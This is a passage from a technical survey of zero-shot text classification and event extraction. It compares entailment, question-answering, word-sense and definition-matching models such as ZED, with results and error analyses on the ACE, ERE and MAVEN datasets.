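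The measure of success was AUC-ROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the label gets a higher "yes" score than a randomly chosen text without it. Guessing gives 50%. The measure needs no threshold, which makes models easier to compare, but a high AUC-ROC doesn't show that anyone could set a good threshold without labelled examples.

The main comparison was with UnifiedQA, a model of the same size trained on many question-answering datasets. Meta-tuning raised AUC-ROC by 3.3 points on average. It improved the result by more than one point on 59.5% of the questions and lowered it by more than one point on 28.1%. Increasing the model's size from 220 million to 770 million parameters had a larger effect, adding 6.3 points. A model with no pre-training scored 50.3% after meta-tuning, about the same as guessing. Zhong and colleagues infer that most of the ability comes from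 pre-training and that meta-tuning makes that ability usable.

Putting similar datasets back into the training data added only 0.7 points, which is surprisingly little given how much resemblance to the training data seemed to matter for Yin and colleagues' entailment models. Zhong and colleagues suspect their collection contained too few similar datasets to show a larger effect. Training for 20 times as long lowered scores on Yin and colleagues' three tests by up to about 3 points, perhaps because the model began to memorise which questions went with which training task.

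On the same tests, a meta-tuned model scored 54.3% on topics, 28.2% on emotions and 48.4% on situations, against 52.1%, 25.2% and 38.0% for the best of the earlier systems. Part of the gain may come from a stronger network, because the meta-tuned model was built on the large version of RoBERTa, while the earlier figures are those Yin and colleagues reported for the smaller version of BERT. Zhong and colleagues describe the comparison as one between models of the same size.

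### Extracting an event step by step

In all of these classification tests, the system is given the text to label, but in event extraction it also has to find that text. Lyu and colleagues built an event extraction system from ready-made entailment and question-answering models and tested it on ACE-2005, a collection of news, weblogs and broadcast transcripts in which annotators had marked 33 types of event.

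In the sentence "China has purchased two nuclear submarines from Russia last month", the event type is transfer of ownership and the trigger is "purchased". The event's *arguments* are the words that fill its *roles*. China is the buyer, Russia the seller, the submarines the artifact and last month the time. The system has to recover all of this in three steps.

First, a separate program finds the words that express actions or events, and the main participants in each. This gives the shorter text "China purchased two nuclear submarines from Russia".

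An entailment model trained on MNLI then takes this text as its premise and scores one hypothesis for each event type. In Lyu and colleagues' slides, "This text is about a transfer of ownership" gets a probability of 0.995. The system accepts the best-scoring type if its probability is above 0.99 and otherwise reports no event. Here, "purchased" becomes the trigger of a transfer of ownership. A yes/no model trained on BoolQ can do the same with questions instead of hypotheses.

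Finally, a span model fills the roles. Transfer of ownership has seven roles, each with its own question. "Who buys something?" should return "China", and "What is bought?" should return "two nuclear submarines". Another program then shortens the second answer to its main word, "submarines". The sentence gives no price, place or beneficiary, so the model should return no answer to those three questions.

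These models were not trained on labelled events, but Lyu and colleagues used 923 labelled ACE sentences to choose the underlying network, the threshold, the form of the hypotheses and the training data for the span model. The ACE results are therefore not fully zero-shot under the definition Aarab uses in the 2026 benchmark, which also rules out using labelled examples to choose a model.

### Results on ACE and ERE

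Lyu and colleagues compared their system with one trained on labelled events. To see which step caused the losses, they also tested their own system with the correct triggers supplied, and with the correct event types supplied as well. They then ran it on a second dataset, ERE, adding only queries for the event types that ACE lacks. All scores are F1 percentages.

| Dataset | System | Trigger found | Trigger with type | Argument found | Argument with role |
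|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Supervised | 78.2 | 74.7 | 59.2 | 56.8 |
| ACE | Zero-shot | 45.5 | 41.7 | 27.0 | 16.8 |
| ACE | Zero-shot, triggers given | – | 83.7 | 38.9 | 24.2 |
| ACE | Zero-shot, triggers and types given | – | – | 44.3 | 27.4 |
| ERE | Supervised | 68.4 | 57.0 | 50.1 | 46.5 |
| ERE | Zero-shot | 39.8 | 31.8 | 23.0 | 15.0 |
| ERE | Zero-shot, triggers given | – | 58.4 | 30.8 | 18.8 |
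| ERE | Zero-shot, triggers and types given | – | – | 47.9 | 27.5 |

On ACE, the zero-shot system scores 33 points below the supervised one on triggers with their types, and 40 points below it on arguments with their roles. Most of the loss on triggers comes from finding them rather than assigning their types. The system found 66% of the real triggers, but only 35% of the words it marked were triggers, so its threshold of 0.99 was evidently too low to keep out ordinary words. When it did find a trigger, it got the type right about 91% of the time. Finding triggers is also hard for systems trained on labelled events. Only 8% of the trigger errors that Du and Cardie counted in their supervised system were wrong types, and the rest were missed triggers or words wrongly marked as triggers.

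Even with the correct trigger and event type, the system finds only about half of the real arguments, and it assigns the wrong role to about 38% of those it finds. For the supervised system, that figure is about 4%.

The earlier *Zero-Shot Transfer Learning for Event Extraction* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2017) trained a system on labelled events of some ACE types and tested it on 23 others. In Lyu and colleagues' comparison, that system scored 49.1 on triggers with types, higher than their own system's 41.7, and about the same on arguments with roles. When the triggers were supplied, Lyu and colleagues' system scored 83.7 and the earlier one 33.5. The tests don't cover the same event types, so the margins are rough. The results suggest that labelled examples of other events help a model find events, and that a general entailment model is already good at identifying their types.

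This ability was much weaker on the new ERE types. With triggers supplied, the type score was 70.4 on types that ERE shares with ACE and 19.0 on the new ones. An appendix to the paper gives the overall score as 80.0 instead of 58.4, which can't be right if the scores for shared and new types are. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2021) count 31 of ERE's 38 types as shared in *Query and Extract*, so about seven are new.

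The model had no training examples for either the shared or the new types, so it can't have done better on the shared types by memorising labelled events. Two differences between the groups could explain the 51-point gap. Lyu and colleagues had tuned the system on ACE, so its settings suited the shared types. The new types also require finer distinctions. In ERE, a conversation in person is a "meet" event, one by letter or phone is "correspondence", and one whose form is unspecified is "contact". "This text is about contact" is true of all three. Lyu and colleagues think the finer definitions are the likely cause, but they didn't test this, for example by adding new types that are easy to tell apart.

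The event types that ERE shares with ACE also scored lower on ERE, at 70.4, compared with 83.7 for all types on ACE. Differences in the texts and annotation habits may have contributed. ERE's longer list of labels may have too, since the system can mislabel a meeting as "contact" on ERE when it would have labelled it correctly on ACE.

### What went wrong with triggers

Lyu and colleagues examined 100 wrong trigger predictions and judged whether each error came from the entailment model, from the way they used it, or from the task itself. A prediction could contain more than one error. The table leaves out a few rare error types.

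| Error | Source | Share (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little context | Use | 19 | "Send" in "it send more", cut from a sentence about troops, becomes a transfer of money |
| Distracting context | Use | 18 | "Decomposing", next to "body", becomes a death |
| Similar types confused | Model | 17 | Attack and injury |
| Context ignored | Model | 11 | "Married" in the title of a show becomes a wedding |
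| Hypothetical event | Task | 10 | "They will not buy it if it is too expensive" |
| Inconsistent annotation | Task | 4 | The trigger of "give birth" is sometimes "give" and sometimes "birth" |
| Trigger never considered | Use | 3 | "Step aside", "dead" |

On this count, faults in how the model was used outnumber faults in the model itself, 40 to 28, but the two are hard to separate. Someone reading "The woman's parents found the decomposing body" would understand that "body" implies a death but that "decomposing" doesn't report one. The premise contains all the information required, so the error could equally count as the model's. Huang and colleagues also found that their system, which worked quite differently, mostly confused event types from the same kind of situation.

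For errors caused by too little context, Lyu and colleagues replaced the shortened premise with the full sentence. This corrected 59% of them. For distracting context, they compared two premises, one with the candidate trigger *t* and one without it, and chose the type whose probability fell most when the trigger was removed:

*ŷ* = argmax<sub>*y*</sub> [*p*(*x*, *y*) − *p*(*x* without *t*, *y*)]

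If "body" alone already suggests a death, removing "decomposing" should change little, and the method should no longer predict death. But it corrected only 18% of these errors. The test was also easy for both repairs, because Lyu and colleagues applied them only to predictions that were already wrong. They therefore couldn't see how often a longer premise would make a correct one wrong. They note that some of the remaining errors came from new distractions in the longer text.

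The system did better when it was given more candidate triggers, even though these included more false ones. Its score for triggers with types was 6.8 points higher with the program that identified the most verbs and nouns as possible events than with the one that identified the fewest.

The choice between statements and questions made the largest difference. Using the entailment model instead of the yes/no model raised the type score by 52.6 points. Part of this gap comes from the amount of training data, as MNLI has about 393,000 training pairs and BoolQ about 9,400. When Lyu and colleagues cut MNLI down to BoolQ's size and retrained the entailment model, its lead shrank to 31.4 points, so the amount of data accounts for about 40% of the gap. They don't explain the rest, but BoolQ's lack of unanswerable questions is a plausible cause. Most of the 33 event types are irrelevant to any given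 sentence, and MNLI's neutral pairs train a model to reject irrelevant statements.

### What went wrong with arguments

The same analysis of 100 wrong arguments gave the following picture.

| Error | Source | Share (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing entity | Model | 24 | "Europe" as the place of a meeting held to review terrorism in Europe |
| Inconsistent annotation | Task | 17 | "Artillery" as the instrument in "artillery fire", a sensible answer that annotators left out |
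| Ungrammatical question | Use | 15 | "Where is the purchased?" |
| Inexact span | Use | 15 | "Morning" instead of "Saturday morning" |
| No answer and no competing entity | Model | 13 | "Artillery" as the answer to "When is the fire?" |
| Too little context | Use | 11 | The argument lies outside the shortened text |
| Role taken too broadly | Model and use | 9 | "In the head" as the place of a shooting |
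| Same entity, different words | Task | 5 | The model gives another mention of the right person |

The questions include the trigger to help the model find the right event, but some are ungrammatical because "Where is the ...?" only works with nouns. Correcting the grammar fixed 40% of the resulting errors, and most of the rest involved questions with no answer. Asking "What is the location of the shot?" instead of "Where is the shot?" fixed only 11% of the errors in which the model had interpreted a role too broadly. When the context was too short, giving the model the full sentence produced a correct answer in 27% of cases and a partly correct one in another 27%.

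The training data for the span model mattered more than any of these repairs. The model trained on QAMR beat the one trained on SQuAD 2.0 by 16.9 points on finding arguments and by 13.6 points on arguments with roles. This is surprising because many event questions have no answer, and of the two datasets, only SQuAD 2.0 contains unanswerable questions. Lyu and colleagues tested three explanations.

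One difference is the length of the text, since QAMR and ACE use single sentences while SQuAD uses paragraphs. The researchers lengthened QAMR's sentences to match SQuAD's paragraphs, either by adding random sentences or by repeating the original, and retrained the model. Its score for arguments with roles fell by 3 points in both cases. Its score for finding arguments hardly changed with random sentences and fell by 4 points with repetition.

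SQuAD's unanswerable questions may also make the model less accurate. Compared with training on an ordinary SQuAD sample of the same size, removing these questions raised the model's score for finding arguments by 7 points but lowered its score for both finding arguments and assigning their roles by 2.

Finally, QAMR asks many questions about each sentence, as event extraction does. Keeping only one question per sentence lowered the scores by 0.5 and 0.2 points compared with keeping several in a dataset of the same size.

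These effects may not simply add up, but if they did, they would explain most of the gap in finding arguments and almost none of the gap in assigning roles. Lyu and colleagues didn't test the resemblance between the questions themselves. In a sample that Michael and colleagues examined, over 90% of QAMR's questions were about a relation between a word in the sentence and one of its participants, such as who joined what. Such questions closely resemble who bought what, which would explain why QAMR helps with roles in particular.

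### Questions that have no answer

The best version of the system used the QAMR model with an answer threshold of zero. Lyu and colleagues found that the threshold made almost no difference, because the model's confidence was nearly always above 0.99. Without training on unanswerable questions or a useful threshold, a model is unlikely to leave a role empty. For the submarine sentence, it would probably fill in a price, a place or a beneficiary that the sentence doesn't give. This fits the scores when the system was given the triggers and types. It found 31% of the real arguments, but only 24% of the arguments it extracted were correct.

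The ability to recognise unanswerable questions transferred poorly from SQuAD to ACE. Lyu and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether a question had an answer, using equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable SQuAD questions. It was right more than 86% of the time on SQuAD and 57% of the time on ACE. They don't report what share of the ACE questions had answers. If it was half, guessing would score 50%, and if it was far from half, always giving the more common answer could beat the classifier.

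Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021), in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, followed this up with 734 simple questions about when and where ACE events happened. They separated unanswerable questions into two kinds. Given "John was born in New York", the question "Where did John marry?" is competitive, because the sentence mentions a place that could be mistaken for the answer. "When was John born?" is non-competitive, because the sentence mentions no time. They fine-tuned the larger version of BERT on SQuAD 2.0, with or without training it on MNLI first. Scores are F1, in per cent.

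| Test questions | SQuAD 2.0 only | MNLI first | MNLI first, contradiction against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 62.4 | 71.7 | 78.1 |
| Unanswerable, competitive | 20.8 | 46.4 | 26.0 |
| Unanswerable, non-competitive | 28.5 | 75.6 | 47.2 |

On SQuAD's own unanswerable questions, the model trained only on SQuAD scored 78.4. It may have done poorly on the non-competitive questions because SQuAD's question writers were told to include a tempting wrong answer every time, so the model had little training on sentences that contain no candidate answer. But that can't explain why it did even worse on the competitive questions, which look more like those in SQuAD.

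Entailment training brought a large improvement. For the last column, Sulem and colleagues used the same MNLI pairs but merged "neutral" with "entailment", so the model only had to separate contradictions from everything else. Much of the gain on unanswerable questions disappeared, which suggests that it came largely from learning to distinguish what a text implies from what it leaves open. A classifier that merges "neutral" with "contradiction", as Yin and colleagues' does, keeps that distinction.

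Du and Cardie trained a span model on 16 ACE roles and tested it on six others, including buyer, victim and vehicle. With questions based on ACE's annotation guidelines, it reached an F1 score of 67.8 on arguments with roles, against 25.7 for picking a named entity at random. Lyu and colleagues' system scored 27.4 with triggers and types supplied. But Du and Cardie's model had learned from other event roles, and its test was easier. They used only sentences that contained at least one of the unseen roles, which removed many of the cases where the correct output was no answer.

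## Word-sense models and matching texts to definitions

A dictionary definition can also express a label. Word-sense disambiguation means working out which of a word's dictionary senses fits a sentence, so a model trained for it has learned to match words in context with definitions. If the agency defines "natural disaster", the model can score how well "tremor" in the report about the port fits that definition. The model scores one word rather than the whole report, which suits event extraction, where each event has a trigger word.

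### Choosing among the senses of one word

*GlossBERT* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) trains BERT to judge whether a definition matches a word's use in a sentence. One example is the word "research" in "Your research stopped when a convenient assertion could be made." WordNet lists four senses of "research", so GlossBERT makes four pairs, each with the same sentence and a different definition. In training, the pair with the correct definition, which begins "systematic investigation", has the label "yes". The pairs with "a search for knowledge" and two verb senses, which begin "inquire into" and "attempt to find out", have the label "no".

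For a new sentence *x* and target word *w*, GlossBERT reads the sentence together with each definition *d* in the word's list of senses, *D*(*w*). It chooses the definition with the highest probability of "yes":

*d̂* = argmax<sub>*d* ∈ *D*(*w*)</sub> *p*(yes | *x*, *w*, *d*)

GlossBERT is therefore a cross-encoder. Its training data was SemCor, which contains 226,036 words that people had labelled with WordNet senses. Across five standard datasets it reached an F1 score of 77.0%, compared with 65.5% for always choosing a word's most common sense. Huang and colleagues also trained a version of BERT with a separate output layer for each dictionary word. That version treats senses as numbers, much as the agency's original classifier treats "sport" and "business", and scored 68.6%. Using the definitions added 8.4 points with the same network and training sentences.

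Definitions also let a model choose senses for which it has no labelled examples. In *Connect-the-Dots*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2021) trained a model on definitions and example sentences from WordNet and five dictionaries for learners of English. For each word, a program matched the definitions in one dictionary with those in another to maximize their total similarity, so that an example sentence from one could be paired with the equivalent definition from the other. After further training on labelled sentences, the larger version of the model scored 72.2% on senses that had no examples in those sentences and 82.3% on senses that had two to four. However, the dictionaries may have contained examples of the same meanings. New definitions apparently cause little difficulty when the model only has to choose among the senses of one word.

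### From senses to categories

Two changes turn such a model into a classifier. Definitions *d<sub>y</sub>* of the labels in the label set *L* replace the word's own senses, and a threshold *τ* allows the answer that none of them fits:

*ŷ* = argmax<sub>*y* ∈ *L*</sub> *p*(yes | *x*, *w*, *d<sub>y</sub>*), if this highest probability is at least *τ*, and otherwise the none class

Finding events uses the same network as word-sense disambiguation but involves a very different choice. To disambiguate "took" in "The thieves took the painting last night", a word-sense model compares the senses of "take", one of which is right. To find events, it has to compare "took" with the definitions of theft, employment, influence and every other type in the label set, then do the same for "thieves", "painting" and "night". Most words in a text express none of the event types, so the model should usually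 reject every definition.

Word-sense training gives a model little practice at rejecting definitions of unrelated words. In the training data of both GlossBERT and the dictionary model, a wrong definition always belongs to the same word as the right one, so neither model had to learn that "painting" has nothing to do with hiring someone. Matches were also more common in training. About 64% of the pairs that Yao and colleagues made from the dictionaries were correct, compared with about one in 900 in the event dataset described below.

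Conversely, entailment models can be used to disambiguate words, and one such experiment suggests how much the list of options matters. In *What do Language Models know about word senses?*, Sainz, Lopez de Lacalle and colleagues (2023) had models choose a word's subject area, for example whether "bank" in a sentence belongs to finance or geography. The best model scored 67.8%, but guessing scored 38.8%, because most words have few possible areas. The models also assigned subject areas to dictionary definitions, choosing from the whole label set. Labels' scores on the two tasks were only weakly correlated (0.32 or 0.41, depending on the template). The longer list isn't the only possible reason, because the texts also differed, as Sainz and colleagues point out.

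A threshold can work when the options are still the senses of one word. In *TartuNLP @ AXOLOTL-24*, Dorkin and Sirts (2024) adapted GlossBERT's method to detect words that had gained a new meaning over time. Their program declared a sense new if none of the word's old definitions reached a probability of 0.35. It came third in a competition, with an F1 score of 0.59 against 0.21 for the organisers' baseline. However, Dorkin and Sirts could choose the threshold using labelled Russian examples, and the agency would have no examples for a new label.

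An older paper, *Zero-Shot Transfer Learning for Event Extraction*, tests a baseline that represents the sense of an event trigger as a vector and picks the event type with the closest vector. It chose the right type for 1.73% of triggers, while random guessing among the 23 types would have been right about 4% of the time.

### The comparison on MAVEN

*Efficient Zero-shot Event Extraction with Context-Definition Alignment* (Zhang, Yao and Yu, 2022) tested question-answering, entailment and word-sense models on the same large label set. The test used MAVEN, a collection of 4,480 Wikipedia articles. *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the largest human-labelled event dataset at the time. Zhang, Yao and Yu give the number of event types as 168 in some places and 186 in another. The correct number is 168, as in the paper that introduced the dataset.

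MAVEN's list of candidate words includes every noun, verb, adjective and adverb, as well as some phrases. In the part used for the comparison, 18,904 of the 98,603 candidates (19%) are events. A system has to find these events and give each one the right type. Even trained annotators don't fully agree on this task. They scored 64.1% on triggers and 73.7% on types, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100% is perfect agreement. They also had an easier choice than the models, because a program suggested 15 likely types for each word.

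The question-answering method came from Du and Cardie, the entailment method from Lyu and colleagues, and the word-sense model from Yao and colleagues. GlossBERT was not in the comparison. Zhang, Wang and Roth (2020) introduced a fourth method, contextual label embeddings, in *Zero-shot Label-Aware Event Trigger and Argument Classification*. It uses BERT without training it on a source task. For the type "attack", they collect news sentences that contain "attack" or one of its synonyms, take BERT's vector for that word in each sentence, and average the vectors. A new trigger gets the type whose average vector is most similar to its own. With the triggers supplied, the method chose the right one of ACE's 33 types 82.9% of the time, but only 40.5% of the time when it used the label words without the sentences.

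Zhang, Yao and Yu propose the last method, ZED. Their results are shown here in per cent. An event counts under "typing" only if the system found it and gave it the right type.

| Method | Precision, finding | Precision, typing | Recall, finding | Recall, typing | F1, finding | F1, typing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 19.33 | 0.11 | 20.05 | 0.11 | 19.68 | 0.11 |
| Most common type | 18.59 | 0.74 | 19.45 | 0.77 | 19.01 | 0.75 |
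| Question answering | 19.76 | 4.19 | 45.18 | 9.58 | 27.49 | 5.83 |
| Entailment | 20.20 | 4.59 | 32.83 | 7.46 | 25.01 | 5.68 |
| Word-sense model | 24.66 | 5.36 | 80.52 | 17.51 | 37.76 | 8.21 |
| Contextual label embeddings | 55.07 | 42.99 | 14.63 | 11.34 | 23.00 | 17.95 |
| ZED | 59.37 | 39.63 | 42.28 | 28.22 | 49.39 | 32.96 |

The three reused models score between 5 and 9 on typing, far above chance but far below the 67.2 of a BERT system trained on MAVEN's labelled examples. ZED scores about half as high as the BERT system.

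The F1 scores for finding events make the reused models look better than they are. The two naive baselines mark about a fifth of the candidates as events, which is close to the true share. A program that marked every candidate would have 19.2% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 score of 32.2%. Of the three reused models, only the word-sense model scores higher than that. Question answering and entailment score lower, as do contextual label embeddings.

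### Two separate failures

The table contains enough information to measure how well each model finds events separately from how well it types them. MAVEN's counts, together with the precision and recall figures, give the share of real events that each model accepted and the share of other words that it wrongly accepted. Dividing typing precision by finding precision gives the share of found events that the model typed correctly.

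| Method | Events accepted (%) | Other words accepted (%) | Right type among events found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 45.2 | 43.5 | 21.2 |
| Entailment | 32.8 | 30.8 | 22.7 |
| Word-sense model | 80.5 | 58.3 | 21.7 |
| Contextual label embeddings | 14.6 | 2.8 | 78.1 |
| ZED | 42.3 | 6.9 | 66.8 |

The question-answering and entailment models each accepted almost as large a share of non-event words as of events. The word-sense model did a little better, but it still accepted more than half of the words it should have rejected. This might be expected, because some sense of the word always fitted during its training.

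They were better at identifying event types. When one of these models accepted a real event, it gave the right type 21% to 23% of the time, compared with 0.6% for random guessing among the 168 types and about 4% for always choosing the most common type. This suggests that the models carried over some knowledge of what the labels mean.

The 78.1% for contextual label embeddings isn't directly comparable with these figures because that method detected only about one event in seven, presumably the clearest ones. Zhang, Yao and Yu attribute the low detection rate to BERT's vectors clustering in a small region. This gives most pairs of words similar scores, which makes it hard to set a threshold between an event and an ordinary word. ZED typed a smaller share of its detected events correctly, but it detected almost three times as many, so it typed more events correctly overall.

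### Domain shift and other explanations

Zhang, Yao and Yu attribute the poor results of the three reused models to "domain shifting" between their original tasks and event extraction. If they mean a change in the kind of text, the evidence is against this explanation. MAVEN's sentences come from Wikipedia, and so do the passages in BoolQ and SQuAD, the usual training sets for question-answering models. ZED was trained on newspaper articles, so it faced a larger change in text, yet it performed best. The example sentences for the contextual label embeddings also came from a newspaper.

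Zhang, Yao and Yu used the same word-sense model to label ZED's training data. ZED scored 32.96 after training on those labels, but the word-sense model scored only 8.21 when it did the classification itself. Its labels were good enough to train ZED, so a lack of knowledge about word meanings doesn't explain its low score either. The most obvious difference is that labeling the data required choosing among a word's senses, while classification required comparing the word with every label. ZED was trained to distinguish the right definition from definitions of unrelated words.

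The number of labels may also account for much of the failure to reject ordinary words. Suppose that such a word passes the threshold for any one wrong label with probability *a*, independently of the other labels. With *T* labels, the probability that it passes for at least one is

1 − (1 − *a*)<sup>*T*</sup>

If errors were independent, an error rate of only 0.22% per label would make a model accept 31% of ordinary words with MAVEN's 168 types, as the entailment model did, and 7% with ACE's 33 types. Real errors aren't independent, because a word wrongly accepted as a theft may well be accepted as a robbery too. But the calculation shows how a threshold that works for a short list can fail for a long one. The entailment system's threshold of 0.99 was chosen on ACE, and Zhang, Yao and Yu ran the earlier systems with their released settings.

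The templates changed as well. Lyu and colleagues had written hypotheses for the types in ACE and ERE, so most of MAVEN's 168 types needed new ones. Zhang, Yao and Yu report no test of different wordings. A model also could not infer the annotation rules from the type names. MAVEN arranges its types in a hierarchy, and annotators used a broad type such as "committing crime" only when no narrower one fitted. A robbery is a crime, so a model that judges whether each label is true of the text has good reason to accept both "robbery" and "committing crime".

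More labels and closer distinctions should make typing harder for every method, but the entailment system lost much more accuracy than contextual label embeddings did. The entailment system gave the right type to 91% of the events it found on ACE and to 23% on MAVEN. For contextual label embeddings, the share fell from 92% to 78%. Part of that difference may be because the embedding method was more selective on MAVEN, where it found 15% of the events, compared with 58% on ACE.

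No experiment in the paper separates these causes. Running the entailment model on 33 of MAVEN's types would show the effect of the longer list, and giving each model the true events would show how well it assigns their types when it doesn't have to find them. Trying several thresholds would show whether the models' scores help identify which words are events. Without such tests, "domain shift" is as vague an explanation here as it was for Lyu and colleagues' results on ACE and ERE.

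### How ZED matches words to definitions

ZED stands for "zero-shot event extraction with definition". Its training starts with the 13,814 verb senses in WordNet. The word-sense model of Yao and colleagues went through articles from the *New York Times* and labelled words with their definitions. For example, "love" in "I love playing basketball" goes with "get pleasure from". The result was 775,000 pairs of a word in context and a definition. (The paper also gives the number of examples as ten for each sense, which would make about 138,000 pairs, so the two figures must count different things.)

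Some of these automatic labels are bound to be wrong, since the best version of the word-sense model scores 71.1% on verbs in the standard tests. Zhang, Yao and Yu chose a training method that they expected to tolerate such errors. They trained two copies of BERT, one for words in context and one for definitions, so that a word and its definition would have similar vectors. Let *e* be the vector of the word, *d* the vector of its definition and *D′* a set of wrong definitions. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

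loss = (1 / |*D′*|) Σ<sub>*d′* ∈ *D′*</sub> max(0, *ε* − [cos(*e*, *d*) − cos(*e*, *d′*)])

Here cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, and *ε* is the margin by which the right definition's similarity should exceed that of each wrong one. The margin was 0.2, and each word had two wrong definitions. Suppose the right definition has a similarity of 0.75 and the wrong ones 0.60 and 0.40. The lead over the first wrong definition is 0.15, which is 0.05 short of the margin, so it adds 0.05 to the sum. The lead over the second is 0.35, so it adds nothing. The loss is the average, 0.025, and reducing it means widening the gap to the first wrong definition.

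Wrong definitions drawn at random are usually easy to reject. Telling "take without the owner's consent" from "engage or hire for work" doesn't teach a model to separate theft from robbery. ZED therefore has a second phase, which Zhang, Yao and Yu call warming. It begins once the label set is known. For each event type, a program finds the most similar definition among the WordNet verb senses and retrieves the newspaper examples that go with it. Training then continues on these examples alone, with the same loss. The wrong definitions now include hard negatives, which resemble the right one.

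To classify a candidate word, ZED compares its vector with the vectors of all 168 type definitions and takes the most similar type. If the similarity is above 0.7, the word becomes an event of that type. Otherwise it is not an event:

*ŷ* = argmax<sub>*y* ∈ *L*</sub> cos(*e*, *d<sub>y</sub>*), if this highest similarity is above 0.7, and otherwise no event

The loss depends only on differences between scores, like the shares that entailment classifiers compute, but the threshold applies to a score's absolute level. ZED also never trains on words that fit no definition, which may be why it still misses more than half of the events and why about 40% of the words it accepts aren't events. Zhang, Yao and Yu don't explain how they chose the threshold of 0.7. They report results on MAVEN's development set because the test labels aren't public, so ZED would have had an advantage if they also used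 that set to choose the threshold.

### What makes ZED better

Removing the warming phase lowered the F1 score for typing by 11.07 points, to 21.89, but the score for finding events by only 1.53 points, to 47.86. Keeping the phase but removing the hard negatives lowered typing by 3.76 points and finding by 0.48. Training with similar definitions evidently helps ZED choose between types but does little to help it recognise that a word is an event.

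Even without warming, ZED scored well above the word-sense model on both measures. This supports the idea that comparing words with unrelated definitions during training matters, but it isn't conclusive, because ZED also differs in its loss, threshold and training sentences.

Zhang, Yao and Yu offer another explanation, that a definition captures the meaning of an event type more accurately than a single word. But the word-sense model also uses definitions, and it scored less than half as high as contextual label embeddings, which use only label words in example sentences, so definitions can't be sufficient on their own. Testing ZED with type names instead of definitions would have shown how much the definitions contribute.

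The definitions also help ZED because they can overlap with its training data. Most of those used for MAVEN's event types came from WordNet, and the published examples are nearly all verb definitions. ZED's training set covers WordNet's verb senses. When a type's definition is already in that set, the program can retrieve the identical definition as the closest match, and the warming phase then trains ZED on automatically labelled examples of the event type itself.

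No annotator labelled those examples, so the result still counts as zero-shot in the usual sense. But these types were less new to ZED than to the entailment model, so part of the 11-point gain from warming may come from having examples for the right label. The agency could expect a smaller gain if it invented a category with no close equivalent among WordNet's verbs.

A definition can also be too narrow. MAVEN's "catastrophe" type has the definition "a violent weather condition", which fits the dataset's many articles about hurricanes but not the tremor that shut the port.

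A few labelled examples helped more than any of these refinements. With 1% of MAVEN's training sentences, or about seven examples per type, ZED's typing score rose above 50. With 10%, ZED reached over 95% of its full-data score.

### Large language models on the same dataset

More recent models have largely overcome the weakness at finding events, but classifying them by type remains difficult. In *DiCoRe*, Parekh, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose language models on 250 examples from MAVEN. GPT-4o, given a direct instruction, scored 61.8 on finding events and 28.9 on classifying them. Llama 3 70B, asked a separate yes/no question for each type as Lyu and colleagues did, scored 63.0 on finding events and 13.9 on classifying them.

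Parekh and colleagues got better results by splitting the task into three steps. The model first names any events it notices in its own words, then maps them to the label set, and finally checks each answer. This doubled Llama 3 70B's typing score to 27.8 and left its finding score almost unchanged at 62.5. The sample is too small for a reliable close comparison with ZED, but these models evidently recognise events more easily than they apply MAVEN's system of types.

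*Event Detection with a Context-Aware Encoder and LoRA for Improved Performance* (Al Monsur, Bommisetty and Kim, 2026) reports a higher zero-shot typing score of 36.1 for Llama 3 8B. No method in the DiCoRe tests scored above 14.4 with a Llama 3 model of that size. The zero-shot instruction printed in the paper doesn't list the event types, and it is hard to see how a model could produce MAVEN's exact labels without them. The score was 64.0 when the instruction included labelled examples.

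### The cost of joint and separate encoding

ZED is also much faster than a cross-encoder. With *N* candidate words and *T* event types, a cross-encoder needs *N* × *T* passes through the network. ZED reads words and definitions separately, so it needs *N* + *T* passes. For the 98,603 candidates and 168 types in the MAVEN comparison, the numbers are

*N* × *T* = 98,603 × 168 = 16,565,304

*N* + *T* = 98,603 + 168 = 98,771

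ZED still compares each word's vector with each definition's vector, but a comparison takes only a few thousand arithmetic operations, while a pass through BERT takes more than a billion. Zhang, Yao and Yu measured a speed-up of almost a hundred times on the same hardware. A program could save even more time, because one pass over a sentence produces a vector for every word in it.

Encoding texts and definitions separately saves the most computation when the label set is long. GlossBERT reads the text together with each definition, which is practical when a word has four senses. Dorkin and Sirts considered matching each word with every definition in a dictionary, since a new meaning might resemble the definition of a different word. They concluded that this would probably require separate encoding.

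Reading the two texts separately has a possible drawback, because the network can't relate individual words of the definition to words of the sentence. In word-sense disambiguation, this doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. The smaller model of Yao and colleagues scored 78.2% when trained only on SemCor, slightly above GlossBERT's 77.0%, and it reads the sentence and the definition separately. If *u* is the vector of the word and *v* that of the definition, a small output layer with weights *W* computes the probability of a match from the two vectors, their difference and their product:

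*p* = softmax(*W*[*u*, *v*, |*u* − *v*|, *u* · *v*])

Zhang, Yao and Yu describe this word-sense model as encoding the word and the definition jointly, and they name that as a main difference from ZED. But in the original paper, which Wenlin Yao also co-wrote, the model encodes them separately. Separate encoding therefore can't explain ZED's lead over the word-sense model. Storing and reusing the word-sense model's vectors could also make it almost as fast as ZED.

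ZED's speed also depends on a label set that stays the same. Its first training phase took about 200 hours on a single graphics processor, but nobody needs to repeat it for new labels. The warming phase took another three hours and is specific to the label set. If the agency added a category, it could encode the new definition in a fraction of a second and use the model as it was, or it could repeat the warming phase to train the model to distinguish the new category from the others.

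## Word cues and instability in entailment classifiers

Yin and colleagues' 2019 results didn't show how much of the entailment models' accuracy came from entailment training, since BERT had already learned a good deal in pre-training. The results also included only one score per model, so readers couldn't tell whether retraining a model would produce a similar classifier. Ma and colleagues tested both points in 2021. They kept the topic, emotion and situation tests and added three datasets. AG News has four kinds of news article, SST-2 has positive and negative sentences from film reviews, and Snips has seven kinds of request to a voice assistant, such as playing music or booking a restaurant.

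### BERT before entailment training

BERT can score pairs of texts without fine-tuning because its pre-training includes next-sentence prediction, in which the model predicts whether one passage follows another. The second passage follows the first in half of the training pairs and comes from elsewhere in the corpus in the other half.

Ma and colleagues used this ability directly to classify text. They paired each text with a sentence for each label, such as "It is related with sports", and ranked the labels by the probability that the text and the sentence belonged together. They tried putting the text first and putting the label's sentence first. The scores are accuracy in per cent, except for emotion and situation, where they are weighted F1.

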